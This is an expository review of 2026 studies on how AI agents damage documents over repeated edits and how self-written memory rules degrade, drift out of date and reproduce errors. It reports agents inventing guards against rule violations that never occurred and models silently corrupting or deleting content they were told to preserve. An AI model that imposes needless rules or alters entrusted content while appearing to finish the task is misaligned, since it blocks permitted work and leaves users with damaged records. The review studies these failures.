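Agents also rewrite ledgers, manuals and code whose content is supposed to stay intact. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested this kind of rewriting with DELEGATE-52, a benchmark of editing tasks from 52 professional fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. The benchmark uses real documents of up to about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process).

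To score an edit without a human-written answer, they used round trips. In one task, the model splits a charity's ledger into separate files by type of expense. A new session then receives only the resulting files and an instruction to merge them back in date order. If $s$ is the original document, $x^{\rightarrow}$ the instruction and $x^{\leftarrow}$ its reverse, then

$$t = \mathrm{LLM}(s;\, x^{\rightarrow}), \qquad \hat{s} = \mathrm{LLM}(t;\, x^{\leftarrow})$$

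A perfect model would return $\hat{s}$ with the same content as $s$. For each field, Laban and colleagues wrote a program that extracts the content of both versions and scores their similarity from 0 to 1. In a recipe, for example, changing "200 grams of butter" to "800 grams of butter" lowers the score, but changing it to "0.2 kilograms of butter" does not.

Ten consecutive round trips make 20 interactions. After the first edit, no session receives the original, so errors do not fade ($b = 1$ in the supplier arithmetic). The table shows the average scores, in percent, for six of the 19 models.

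| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

The best three models lost an average of 25% of the content, and the average loss across all 19 models was about half. Python code was an exception, which 17 of the 19 models handled without loss. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept at least 98% of the content in only 11 of the 52 fields. GPT-5.4 did worse on longer documents, scoring 91% after 20 interactions on documents of 1,000 tokens but 60% on documents of 10,000.

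About 80% of the loss came from a few round trips that each lost at least ten points, though the averages suggest a steady decline. Gemini 3.1 Pro had at least one such failure in 38% of its runs. Weaker models mainly deleted content, while the strongest mainly kept it but introduced errors, which are probably harder for a reader to spot than a missing section.

Laban and colleagues also warn that results after two interactions can be a poor guide to results after 20. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after two but 16 points apart after 20. Their scores support the warning much more for the amount of loss than for the ranking of the 19 models, which is nearly the same after two interactions as after 20 (a rank correlation of 0.97). A short test can therefore help an organization choose a model, but it will not show how much of a document will survive.

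### What the round trips can show

A round trip, meaning an edit followed by its reversal, measures whether content survives but not how good the edit was. A model that only partly completes the first edit has less to undo. A model acting as judge found such partial attempts in 17% of the steps it examined, so the scores may be slightly too high. When a score is low, the method cannot show which of the two edits caused the damage. It also excludes ordinary summarizing, because a summary cannot be reversed. DELEGATE-52 therefore measures accidental damage to text that a model should have preserved, and it cannot be used to estimate how much distortion a weekly summary introduces.

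In May 2026 the Microsoft Research team published a clarification, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. It describes the benchmark as a stress test of long editing chains with little human checking, not a measure of task success. It adds that production systems can reduce the damage with verification steps and specialized tools.

Tools were the most disputed part of the results. Laban and colleagues gave four models basic tools for reading files, writing files and running code, and their final scores fell by an average of six points. GPT-5.4's score fell from 71.5 to 68.3. In the Hacker News thread *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate*, the programmer Simon Willison objected that reading and then writing a whole file still passes all of its text through the model. Modern coding agents have commands that replace a single passage without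 rewriting the rest of the file.

The objection is fair, though the models could also have made targeted changes by running code, and GPT-5.4 used code alone for 45% of its edits. The result shows that giving a model file access is not enough to protect a document. Well-designed editing tools might still protect it, and Laban and colleagues note that their system was not state of the art.

Newer models probably lose less. The scores rose from 14.7 for GPT-4o to 71.5 for GPT-5.4, which was released 16 months later. The newest model in the test dates from March 2026. Even with better tools and models, agents can still damage parts of a document outside the passage they are working on. *DocOps* (2026), a later benchmark in which agents edit PDFs, slides and spreadsheets, describes edits that look right where they were made but leave outdated pages in the finished file or break a spreadsheet's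 formulas.

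## How agents turn past cases into rules, and why wrong rules return

A record such as "Unreliable supplier" is about one company. Agents also write rules for later agents to follow in new cases. Suppose three of the manufacturer's overseas suppliers deliver late during a port strike, and an agent reads their logs and writes "Order two weeks early from overseas suppliers". If this rule is wrong, it affects every overseas order, including orders from suppliers that have never been late. Agents then use the logs of those orders to write the next rules.

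### From logs to lessons

A rule usually starts with the log of a finished task. The software gives the log to a language model, often with a note on whether the task succeeded, prompts it for anything that could help with similar tasks, and stores the answer. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) tested two well-known methods of this kind in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*. Agent Workflow Memory writes step-by-step procedures from successful runs and puts all of them in the agent's context. ReasoningBank also uses failed runs. Each of its lessons has a title, a sentence on when to use it and some advice, and the agent receives only the lessons that seem most relevant to its task. Many systems also consolidate their records by rewriting a growing pile of them into fewer, more general ones.

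Good rules can help a lot. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) tested an agent on 30 tasks in a simulated set of everyday apps. GPT-5.5 had written pairs of skills for the agent, each with a correct and an incorrect procedure for the same purpose. The agent completed 23% of the tasks without skills, 40% with the correct ones and 20% with the incorrect ones. The difference between 23% and 20% is one task, so the harm from the incorrect skills was mainly that the agent missed the improvement it could have had.

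### What happens as updates accumulate

In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied consolidation under favorable conditions. They built a stream of puzzles in which a model sees pairs of colored grids, works out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second, and writes a program that makes the same change to a new grid. The puzzles come from six families. In one, the change applies to the largest object, and in another to whatever lies inside a frame. The model learned from correct solutions, so errors in the logs could not explain any wrong rules.

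In one test, GPT-5.4 built up rules from 33 puzzles that it could already solve at least half the time without memory. The researchers ran the whole procedure ten times. An epoch is one pass through the puzzles.

| Memory | Average accuracy | Puzzles solved in at least one of ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 33 of 33 |
| Rules after 1 epoch | 55.1% | 22 of 33 |
| Rules after 10 epochs | 38.5% | 20 of 33 |

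The 33 of 33 result follows from how the researchers chose the puzzles. Choosing them by their scores without memory probably also makes the 58.5% slightly too high, which could explain the small drop after one epoch. It can't explain the fall from 55.1% to 38.5%, because both figures come from agents with rules and differ only in how often the model had updated those rules. The paper's abstract has a more dramatic result from 19 puzzles, but the abstract gives 54% as the share GPT-5.4 failed, while the main text gives 54% as the share it solved.

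On those 19 puzzles, GPT-5.4 averaged 70.0% over ten runs when it wrote its rules in one update from all the solutions, but 55.8% when it updated them after every puzzle. The solutions were the same, so the difference must come from how the model processed them.

### Three faults in the rules

Agents sometimes group the wrong cases together. A model that could keep raw puzzles took 71 rounds, or 568 examples, before its store covered all six families. A model that had to write rules every round, from eight new examples, often merged puzzles from different families into one rule. The purchasing agent would make this mistake if it counted a supplier's flooded factory as another case of slow overseas shipping.

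Agents also drop the conditions under which a rule holds. "Order two weeks early during the port strike" is good advice until an agent drops "during the port strike", as another dropped "one disputed" from the March summary. Zhang and colleagues found this in a household simulation, where some tasks require moving an object and others require cleaning it on the way. The more lessons the agent drew from one type of task, the more they interfered with the other. In a simulated science laboratory, one agent kept a single set of lessons across 15 tasks, and another started a new set for each. The first accumulated overgeneral lessons about five times as fast, according to a language model that judged them.

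The third fault is overfitting to a narrow range of cases. When the researchers repeatedly gave the model puzzles from a single family, its rules kept working on exact repeats but failed on simple variations. A purchasing agent whose logs all came from December might mistake holiday delays for normal delivery times.

Zhang and colleagues restricted what GPT-5.4 could see and change when it wrote rules, to find out which part of the updating causes the damage. The model updated its rules after each of 400 puzzles, then used them on 50 new puzzles from the same families.

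| What the model could do at each update | Accuracy on new puzzles |
|---|---|
| Add, delete and rewrite rules | 43.2% |
| Only add rules, with the old ones visible | 50.0% |
| Add and delete rules, but not rewrite them | 64.0% |
| Only add rules, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the raw solutions and write no rules | 76.6% |

These figures don't quite support Zhang and colleagues' claim that rewriting is the most damaging step. Forbidding it gained about seven points, whereas hiding the old rules gained another 20. The advantage of hiding them disappeared when the model learned from eight puzzles at a time, perhaps because old mistakes then had only 50 updates, instead of 400, in which to influence new rules. Hiding old rules is also impractical, since a model can't avoid duplicating rules it can't see, and in the tests with eight puzzles the store of rules eventually became too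 large for the context. Even the best set of rules did worse than the raw solutions, so the model lost some information when it first wrote a rule.

Without any memory, GPT-5.4 solved 38.6% of the new puzzles. The rules it kept rewriting had therefore become nearly useless, but they had not made it worse at solving new puzzles.

### Agents that manage their own memory

A capable agent might avoid these faults if it could decide what to keep in memory. Zhang and colleagues let four models freely inspect, revise and delete their memories using OpenCode, a general-purpose coding agent. They tested each model on 50 puzzles at several points along the way.

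| Model | No memory | Best score with memory | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four models first improved and then declined. With only 50 puzzles, the best of several scores is partly luck, so measuring from it exaggerates the decline. GPT-5.5's best score was just one puzzle above its score without memory. But GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each fell 11 puzzles from their peaks, which is harder to attribute to chance. Claude Sonnet 5 stayed above its score without memory, so an organization that compared only its starting and final scores would have seen a gain of eight points and missed the loss of ten.

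Memory length is not the main cause. When Zhang and colleagues padded the prompt with other puzzles to about 790,000 tokens, accuracy fell by less than four points. They also automatically improved the prompt for a model whose rules had already gone bad, which raised accuracy from 47.9% to 66.3%. The winning prompt included an instruction to treat any stored strategy as a tentative hint.

### When chance becomes a lesson

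The puzzle solutions in these experiments were always correct, but ordinary logs also include results that are due to luck. For example, a reliable supplier sometimes misses a delivery, and an unreliable one sometimes delivers on time. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested whether written lessons cause such chance results to affect later decisions. Nakayashiki published the full protocol before running the experiment.

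The study used 256 invented office tasks, such as sending invoices, each with a choice of two tools. In a log of 180 to 365 runs per tool, one tool had succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the other 50% to 70%. In the most revealing condition, an agent had picked the better tool, which then failed with a temporary error. A model wrote a lesson from that run, following a lightly adapted version of ReasoningBank's instructions. A new session of the same model then chose a tool for the next run. It had the full log, the result of the failed run and the lesson.

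Across 11 models, the new session chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time when the prompt included the lesson, and 0.4% of the time when an irrelevant note replaced it. The prompt reported the earlier failure in both cases, and the lesson added no new observation about either tool. The lesson had this effect only when the prompt also reported the failure. When the prompt reported that the previous run had succeeded, the same lesson led to the worse tool just 0.2% of the time. Nakayashiki notes that the lesson both gives advice and repeats that the tool failed, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

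Some switches to the worse tool may have been reasonable. In half of the tasks, an agent might reasonably have suspected that the better tool had developed a fault, and there the lesson's effect was 18 percentage points. In the other half, the log included a statement that failures were independent of one another, and the effect was about 4 points. The lesson had a clear effect on six models, and for the other five the analysis ruled out an effect of ten points or more. After reading its own lesson, Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39% of the time, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did.

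In one lesson, Qwen advised trying the other backup tool in the same run if the first one failed. The next session ignored this condition and applied the advice to its first choice in a new run. In another task, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a lesson that treated a similar failure in the opposite way: "One failure is expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)".

Lucky successes with the worse tool had almost no effect on the next session, which chose that tool 0.4% of the time with the lesson and 0.3% with an irrelevant note. The difference between lucky successes and unlucky failures may come from the instructions for writing lessons, though Nakayashiki did not test this directly. After a failure, ReasoningBank's instructions tell the writer to think about why the run failed and how to prevent it, which implies that something needs fixing. When Nakayashiki added a note telling the writer to judge the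 decision only by what the agent had known beforehand, the rate of wrong choices after an unlucky failure fell from 11.6% to 7.5%. Using the same instruction after successes and failures, with the option of recommending no change, reduced it to 3.1%. Neither change worked for every model. The study also did not include a tool that had really broken, so these instructions might make agents slower to learn from failures that do matter.

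### Rules against failures that never happened

Models sometimes write a rule against a failure that didn't occur. In *Phantom Guardrails*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave five models logs from a simple board game and a menu of guards, which are programs that repair or block an agent's moves. One guard blocked "special-rule violations". The logs contained no such violations and labeled every move as legal, so the right response was to add no guard.

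With plain logs, the models never enabled this guard in 60 runs. When some of the games happened to include a repeated square, they enabled it in 15 of 60 runs and described the repetition as a violation. Some real board games have rules about repetition, and the models seem to have borrowed one. They never enabled the guard in 180 runs with other patterns that resembled no familiar rule, such as moves along a diagonal.

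The invented violations disappeared when the prompt stated that the list of rules was complete, and also when the instruction no longer described the games as failing. Eleven of the 15 cases came from one model, GLM-5.1, so the experiment is better evidence of what can trigger such rules than of how common they are.

The researchers then let the models propose guards over four rounds. The software kept every guard that did not lower the score and never removed one. The number of runs with the needless guard rose from one to 11 out of 60, even though the instruction did not assume there had been failures. The guard blocked nothing, so it did not lower the score and the software kept it. When the software required a confirmed failure that the guard would have prevented, no run acquired the needless guard. When the test included real failures, all 60 runs still adopted the guards they needed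 under this stricter requirement.

### How a wrong rule returns

A rule that changes what agents do also changes the logs they use to write later rules. Ye and colleagues saw this in web browsing tests. When an agent needed the distance between two places, the map website sometimes failed to load. The agent instead estimated the distance with the haversine formula, which gives the length of the shortest path between two points on a sphere. The estimate was occasionally close enough to count as correct, so the agent stored the method as a lesson and used it on later tasks instead of the website's route planner. The earlier the agent stored the lesson, the more often it came up again.

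Early accidents like this can make identical agents diverge. In 17 of 24 comparisons, scores varied more between runs with memory than without it, though each comparison had only three runs. Task order also mattered. In the usual order, which starts with easier tasks, ReasoningBank gained an average of 1.5 percentage points over an agent without memory, a difference that could be due to chance. In shuffled order, it lost 4.5 points. Giving the lesson writer more information, including the grading criteria and a record of failed clicks, recovered 31% of the loss, but the agent still did worse than without memory.

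Wang, Panaganti and Zhou call the general mechanism error reproduction. In error propagation, an agent retrieves a wrong record and acts on it. In error reproduction, those actions leave logs from which an agent writes a new record with the same error. The port-strike rule could return in four steps:

1. **Rule.** The store contains "Order two weeks early from overseas suppliers", although the strike has ended.
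2. **Action.** The purchasing agent retrieves the rule and orders early.
3. **Log.** The parts arrive well before the factory needs them, and the log accurately records early orders and no shortages.
4. **New rule.** Another agent, which has never seen the first rule, reads the log and writes "Early ordering prevents shortages of overseas parts".

The parts would have arrived in time even if ordered at the normal time. But the log contains no orders placed then for comparison, so it seems to support the new rule.

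Suppose an employee now deletes the first rule, $s_0$. Let $S$ be the stored rules, $D$ the stored rules that descend from $s_0$, and $M$ the logs. A minus sign marks the state before the deletion and a plus sign the state after it. If the employee deletes a set of rules $R$, then

$$S^+ = S^- \setminus R, \qquad D^+ = D^- \setminus R, \qquad M^+ = M^-$$

When $R$ contains only $s_0$, all the descendants and logs remain, just as the second supplier summary stayed wrong after the employee corrected the first. "Early ordering prevents shortages" is still in the store, and if the employee deletes that as well, an agent can write it again from the same logs. Removing the error permanently may require tracing which rules were in the agent's context when it produced each log, and which logs each later rule came from. Most of the products described earlier would need extra provenance records for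 this.

A wrong rule need not return, though. Wang and colleagues divide the chance of its return into three parts. Let $q$ be the probability that the writer works from logs that an agent produced with a faulty rule in its context. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that the new rule is then faulty too, and $\eta$ the probability that the store accepts it. The probability that a single round of rule writing adds a faulty descendant is

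$$q\,\alpha\,\eta$$

If the three values were 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, one round in ten would add a faulty descendant. Reducing any of them to zero would prevent this. All three values can change as the store changes, so their product is not a growth rate. A high $\alpha$ also doesn't prove that the old rule caused the new fault, because the writer might have made the same mistake from other logs.

### How strong the evidence for reproduction is

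Wang and colleagues compared four kinds of memory on simulated household tasks, online shopping and elementary science. They used three models, which gives nine settings. Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks. After every round, the researchers froze its memory and tested it on tasks it had not seen. The table shows average success after the final round and the score of an agent without memory.

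| What the agent keeps | Average success over nine settings |
|---|---|
| No memory | 40.6% |
| Stored rules and other derived guidance | 49.0% |
| Raw logs and stored guidance | 49.3% |
| Raw logs | 53.5% |
| Raw logs, with guidance written for each task and then discarded | 59.9% |

Despite the paper's title, the agent with stored guidance did better than the agent without memory in all nine settings. The agent with raw logs usually did better still, and the agent with temporary guidance beat both in every setting. Discarding its guidance was not that agent's only advantage, because it also learned from past results whether to write guidance for a task and what kind to write.

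A second comparison isolates the effect of storage more closely. Both versions of the agent wrote guidance for the current task, but one discarded it afterwards and the other stored it for later retrieval. With Llama-4-Scout, discarding the guidance raised success from 26.7% to 54.7% on household tasks and from 34.0% to 46.3% on shopping. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, the gains were much smaller, from 92.7% to 96.0% and from 47.3% to 54.0%. Storing guidance therefore lowered success in all four settings tested, but this doesn't show that errors led to new ones, because agents may have kept retrieving the same bad guidance.

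The most direct evidence is a provenance analysis in the paper's appendix. Wang and colleagues flagged a stored rule as possibly harmful if at least three test tasks had retrieved it and success on those tasks was at least five percentage points lower than on the others. In most of the six settings, rules with a flagged ancestor were more likely to be flagged themselves. The largest gap was 55 percentage points, for Llama-4-Scout on household tasks.

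The pattern fits error reproduction, but task difficulty is another plausible explanation. If agents retrieve a sound rule mainly for hard tasks, its success rate will be low and the analysis will flag it. Its descendants may well concern the same tasks and be flagged too. The appendix does not report how many rules were in each group or how uncertain the gaps are. Wang and colleagues describe the results as associations, not causal effects, and say the results do not show that decline is inevitable. In the haversine case, it is easier to trace how an action led to a lesson and how that lesson affected later actions, but this is only one case.

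### The case for keeping rules

Rules often help most when an agent has little experience. In Zhang and colleagues' shopping tests, Agent Workflow Memory raised success from 20% without memory to 64% with procedures drawn from eight examples, but success fell back to 20% with 128 examples. Rules can also work better than raw logs. Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 74% of app tasks with a system that maintains a written playbook, compared with at most 70% with raw logs. But on household tasks, all three models tested did better with raw logs.

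Checking rules before storing them can also help, but even rules that pass a check can be worse than guidance written for the task at hand. When GPT-5.5 screened each new rule, Wang and colleagues' agent with stored guidance improved from 38.7% to 46.0% on shopping tasks. But adding the screened rules to the agent that otherwise discarded its guidance after each task lowered its success from 56% to 44%.

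Wang and colleagues' agent usually wrote temporary guidance from about five retrieved logs, which are too few to show some patterns. For example, someone might need to compare hundreds of deliveries to notice that a supplier is late only in the last week of each quarter. Writing a rule from many cases at once is also safer. GPT-5.4 solved 59.0% of new puzzles when it updated its rules after every 32 puzzles, compared with 43.2% when it updated them after each one.

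That is still well below the 76.6% it got with raw solutions, but raw solutions use far more tokens. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, a prompt with 400 solved puzzles came to about 250,000 tokens, and one with 1,200 came to about 733,000. At that rate, a million-token context would hold roughly 1,600 puzzles. A company that handles thousands of support tickets a month would soon have more logs than any agent could read before each task, so it would need either a way to pick out the few that matter or rules that cover the rest.

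## Why agents follow what they find in memory

Memory software usually retrieves the records most similar to the agent's task, which may be wrong. Agents tend to repeat what they find in these records, including the mistakes.

### Retrieval by similarity

An embedding model converts a text into a vector, which is a list of numbers, so that texts about related things get vectors pointing in similar directions. Let $u$ be the vector for the current task and $v_i$ the vector for the task in stored record $i$. A common measure of resemblance is the cosine of the angle between them:

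$$\mathrm{sim}(u, v_i) = \frac{u \cdot v_i}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v_i \rVert}$$

The score is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The software scores every record and puts the few with the highest scores into the agent's context.

The score depends on what a record is about. If the purchasing agent looks up whether a supplier delivers on time, the rating "Unreliable supplier" will score highly, and it will keep that score even after an employee has shown that the rating is wrong. A correction in the same memory store might score higher or lower, depending on its wording.

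A record in the context can serve as a worked example. Language models readily imitate patterns in their context, which is why people often put sample questions and answers in a prompt. A stored task with its solution has the same form. The record also usually comes without information about its reliability, such as how many deliveries a rating is based on or which records the software left out. Liu and Zhao found that models seldom treat a memory as unreliable without a reason.

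### Four rules for storing past work

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) used three agents to study how an agent's past work affects its later work. The first writes code to answer clinicians' questions about health records and retrieves four past tasks each time. The second predicts the path of a self-driving car using one past example, and the third identifies types of attack in network traffic using three. Each agent began with 100 or 180 examples and worked through 1,200 to 2,392 tasks.

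The researchers compared four rules for adding finished tasks to the store. Under the first, the store never changed. Under the second, the agent stored everything. Under the third, a language model decided what to keep. Under the fourth, which was meant to simulate a human reviewer, software compared each output with the known right answer and kept only the good ones.

| Rule for adding records | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
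|---|---|---|---|
| Add nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Add everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Add what a model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Add what matches the right answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Following past work can be very useful. The health-records agent more than doubled its accuracy when it added only correct examples to its store. When it stored everything, it did worse than with its original 100 examples. It answered only 13% of the questions correctly, so about 87% of the records it added were wrong.

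The model's approval was a crude filter for this agent because it showed only that the model considered the task finished. The store grew by about 1,780 records, but the agent gave only about 750 correct answers in the whole run, so at most about 42% of the added records were correct. Accuracy was still more than twice as high as when the agent stored everything. The driving agent did worse with a model filtering its records than with a store that never changed. For network attacks, the first three rules gave results within a point of one another, and differences that small could easily be chance.

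### Similar tasks, similar answers

Xiong and colleagues also measured how closely each new output resembled the output in the retrieved record. For the health-records agent, they used a tool that detects plagiarism in code. As the store grew, the agents found past tasks that were more similar to the current one, and their outputs became more similar to the old outputs. The researchers call this "experience-following".

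The correlation alone doesn't prove that the agents were copying, because similar tasks often have similar right answers. For a better test, the researchers compared the driving agent's performance under each rule with that of a version that received the same retrieved examples, but with the correct paths in place of the stored ones. Any difference between the two came from errors in the stored paths.

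The agent with its own stored paths immediately did worse than the version with correct paths. The gap widened over time both when the agent stored everything and when a model chose what to keep. With the strict filter, the gap gradually closed, and after about 2,000 tasks the agent was doing better than the other version. Error reproduction would cause a widening gap like the one in the first two cases. But the agent's own records also gradually outnumbered the correct examples it started with, which could widen the gap even if no error produced another.

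Most of these runs used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Xiong and colleagues repeated some of the driving tests with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 and found the same trends. Those tests covered only the unchanging store and versions of the strict filter, so they don't show whether storing everything would have harmed the larger models. The strict filter is also hard to reproduce in practice because it requires knowing the right answers, and an organization that already had them would have little need for the agent.

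### Old solutions in new code

Coding agents provide more recent evidence. In *MemDev-Bench*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested five memory systems with Claude Code, always using the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The agent first worked through a series of tasks from one software project in their original order, and a memory system turned its work into stored notes. The researchers then froze the notes and had the agent attempt a new task from the same project three times.

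On 133 hard tasks, the agent succeeded in 35.3% of attempts without memory and in up to 42.6% with it. In that best case, memory turned failure into success in 12.1% of attempts and success into failure in 4.8%. The gains came mainly from better edits to files the agent would probably have found anyway.

Memory had much less room to help on 50 tasks that the agent could usually solve, because the agent succeeded in 94.0% of attempts without it. With memory, the five systems averaged 94.9% when the history contained only related tasks and 93.5% when it also contained unrelated ones. These differences are too small to show that memory made the agent worse overall. But unrelated history seems to have added failures without removing much of the benefit. On the hard tasks, it raised the share of attempts that memory spoiled from 7.1% to 8.0%, while the share that memory rescued hardly changed.

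Chen, Liu and colleagues studied how memory causes failures on 76 tasks that the agent had solved in all three attempts without memory. They read the failed attempts with memory and counted only those in which a stored record had visibly shaped the decision that went wrong. They found 115 such failures, about 3% of the attempts with memory on these tasks. The agents tended to treat a record as the solution without checking whether it suited the current task.

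The researchers sorted the failures into four types, and some failures belonged to more than one. The purchasing examples in the table are invented.

| Type | What the agent does | A similar mistake in purchasing |
|---|---|---|
| Compatibility mismatch | Adopts a record whose assumptions don't fit the task | Uses a formula for weekly deliveries with a supplier that delivers monthly |
| Misapplied transfer | Applies an old solution to the wrong component or stage | Allows extra time for production when the delay was at customs |
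| Scope expansion | Extends an old solution further than the task requires | Orders all of a supplier's parts early when only one was at risk |
| Failure to revise | Keeps following a record despite conflicting evidence | Keeps ordering early after the warehouse reports that it is full |

Misapplied transfer was the most common error, and it often happened after the agent had found the right files. Compatibility mismatches were most frequent when the history contained only related tasks. A closely related record can therefore be especially misleading, because it is easy to overlook the details that make it unsuitable.

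Giving the agent complete logs of its earlier work instead of notes didn't solve this problem. The agent needed about a third fewer steps, but on the 50 easier tasks, the share of attempts that the logs spoiled rose from 0.7% to 4.2% when the logs included unrelated work.

### Records that used to be true

A record that was accurate when one agent wrote it can be wrong by the time another reads it. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, tested this with simulated tasks in which an agent had to choose a tool. A hidden condition determined which tool would work, and that condition reversed partway through the test. An agent that kept every record did well before the reversal but succeeded only 21% of the time afterwards, compared with 31% for an agent without memory. An agent using TEPA, a memory system that withdraws a record once enough newer evidence contradicts it, succeeded 95%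 of the time.

One alternative replaced an old record only when the agent succeeded with a different tool. It also scored 21%. An agent that keeps following the old record has little chance of finding the new tool, so nothing replaces the record.

Zhou and colleagues also derive a condition under which a store is worse than no memory. Let $r$ be the probability that retrieval returns an outdated record, $u$ the probability that the agent then follows it, and $g$ the improvement in success that the agent gets from records that are still valid. Memory does more harm than good if

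$$r\,u > g$$

If retrieval returned an outdated record half the time and the agent followed it in 60% of those cases, valid records would have to raise the success rate by 30 percentage points to offset the harm. Memory is more likely to do net harm when the agent would do well without it. In one test, after users' preferences reversed, an agent without memory succeeded 84% of the time, while one that kept every record succeeded 14% of the time.

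However, a fixed program made the choices in all these tests, not a language model, so the results show what outdated records can do to an agent that follows them, but not how often a language model would follow them. In a separate test, Zhou and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Flash answer questions about facts that had changed. It got 58% right when the store held both old and new facts, and 89% when the store held only the latest. This is good evidence that outdated records mislead language models, but the test did not include a model without memory, so it can't show whether the store with outdated facts was worse than having no store.

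An agent may use outdated facts even when it has also found the current ones. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*, gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash 306 questions about long conversations, along with every passage needed to answer them. It failed on 36. Judges based on two different models agreed that in 16 of these cases it had used an outdated or incomplete version of the facts. Human annotators found fewer such cases, so 16, or about 5% of all the questions, is probably too high.

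The problem was much more common in conversations that the researchers designed to cause it. In some, a user changed a number but didn't mention that another number, calculated from it, also had to change. In others, the old value was more prominent than the new one. With the whole conversation in context, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 15% of 322 questions correctly and gave the wrong answer the researchers had planned on 64% of them. These tests don't measure how often the problem occurs in ordinary work, but they show that a model can have the current facts in context and still use the wrong ones. The purchasing agent would make the same kind of mistake if it read that a supplier's delivery time had doubled but kept the old reorder date.

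### Does machine-written text have an advantage?

Agents might also follow stored notes because a model wrote them. Retrieval might rank machine-written text higher than human-written text, or the model reading it might rely on it more.

Whether a retriever, the model that ranks texts, favors machine-written text depends on how developers trained it. In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested 13 retrievers on 14 datasets that pair human-written passages with a language model's rewrites of the same content. Five of the retrievers were trained on large collections of searches in which people had labeled the relevant passages. All five tended to rank the machine-written versions higher on every dataset, though not always by a statistically significant margin.

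General-purpose embedding models gave mixed results. GTE favored machine-written text on 13 of the 14 datasets, while BCE favored human-written text on 12. Agent memory systems can use these models, as Xiong and colleagues' health-records agent did, so an organization can't assume that its retriever favors either kind of text.

Huang and colleagues suggest that the bias comes from the training data. Passages that people label as relevant tend to be more fluent than other passages and to use slightly more specific words, and machine-written text shares these features. A retriever can therefore learn to favor the features instead of relevance. When the researchers trained three other retrievers on labeled searches, all three shifted toward machine-written text.

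*Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) also finds that training determines the bias, and that training on one collection of human-written text shifted retrievers toward human writing. But it finds that perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is to a language model, does not adequately explain the results, which counts against fluency as the main cause. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) finds no consistent preference in older retrieval methods that match keywords.

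The evidence on readers is also mixed. In a 2025 experiment by Laurito and colleagues, five models, all from 2024 or earlier, chose between two descriptions of the same product, one written by a person and one by a model. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalyzed the data. All five models chose GPT-4's descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while human judges chose them 36% of the time. The models showed no detectable extra preference for their own writing. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the question bears on its business.

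A model may prefer its own writing without trusting it more as a source of facts. In *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 rated their own passages higher for general quality. When the models had to answer questions from the passages, they showed no overall preference for their own text, and the accuracy of the passages mattered more than who wrote them. However, Llama 2 still favored its own passages when rating how well they would answer a question.

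An earlier study by Tan and colleagues found that models favored machine-written passages over retrieved ones even when the machine-written ones were wrong. Żatuchin points out that a model's own passage repeats the answer the model would already give, so the model may have favored the passage because its content matched that answer.

Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026) come closest to separating style from content in *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG pipelines*. They asked four models 2,391 questions, giving them the same retrieved documents in 14 versions, including originals, extracts, summaries and paraphrases. Accuracy depended mainly on whether the rewritten text still contained the answer, and being machine-written did not in itself improve it. There is therefore little reason to think that agents follow factual records because of a machine-written style.

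Models may also respond to a label that names the source. In 2024, Bo, Mok and Anderson showed eight models ten past predictions from a human expert and ten from an algorithm (*Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, 2026). One source was right 90% of the time and the other 50%. The models had said they trusted human experts more, but most bet on the algorithm too often, even when it was the worse source. When the researchers repeated the tests in January 2026 with GPT-5, Llama 4 and Claude 4.5 models, the bias in the bets was much smaller and the models chose the better source more often.

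### Are stronger models harder to mislead?

Larger models also did better in Bo and colleagues' betting tests, in both 2024 and 2026. But the prompt included each source's past results, so the models had enough information to judge the source. Few memory records include similar information.

*Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) describes a harder case, in which models whose memory lacked the original details received a confident but false correction. Claude Sonnet adopted the false value in 9% of trials and Claude Opus in 3%. In the rest, they declined to answer. When the original source was available, the strongest models also resisted repeated pressure and a fabricated source, while a small 8-billion-parameter model gave in. Stronger models therefore seem less likely to accept a false claim, but a model that declines to answer still hasn't completed its task.

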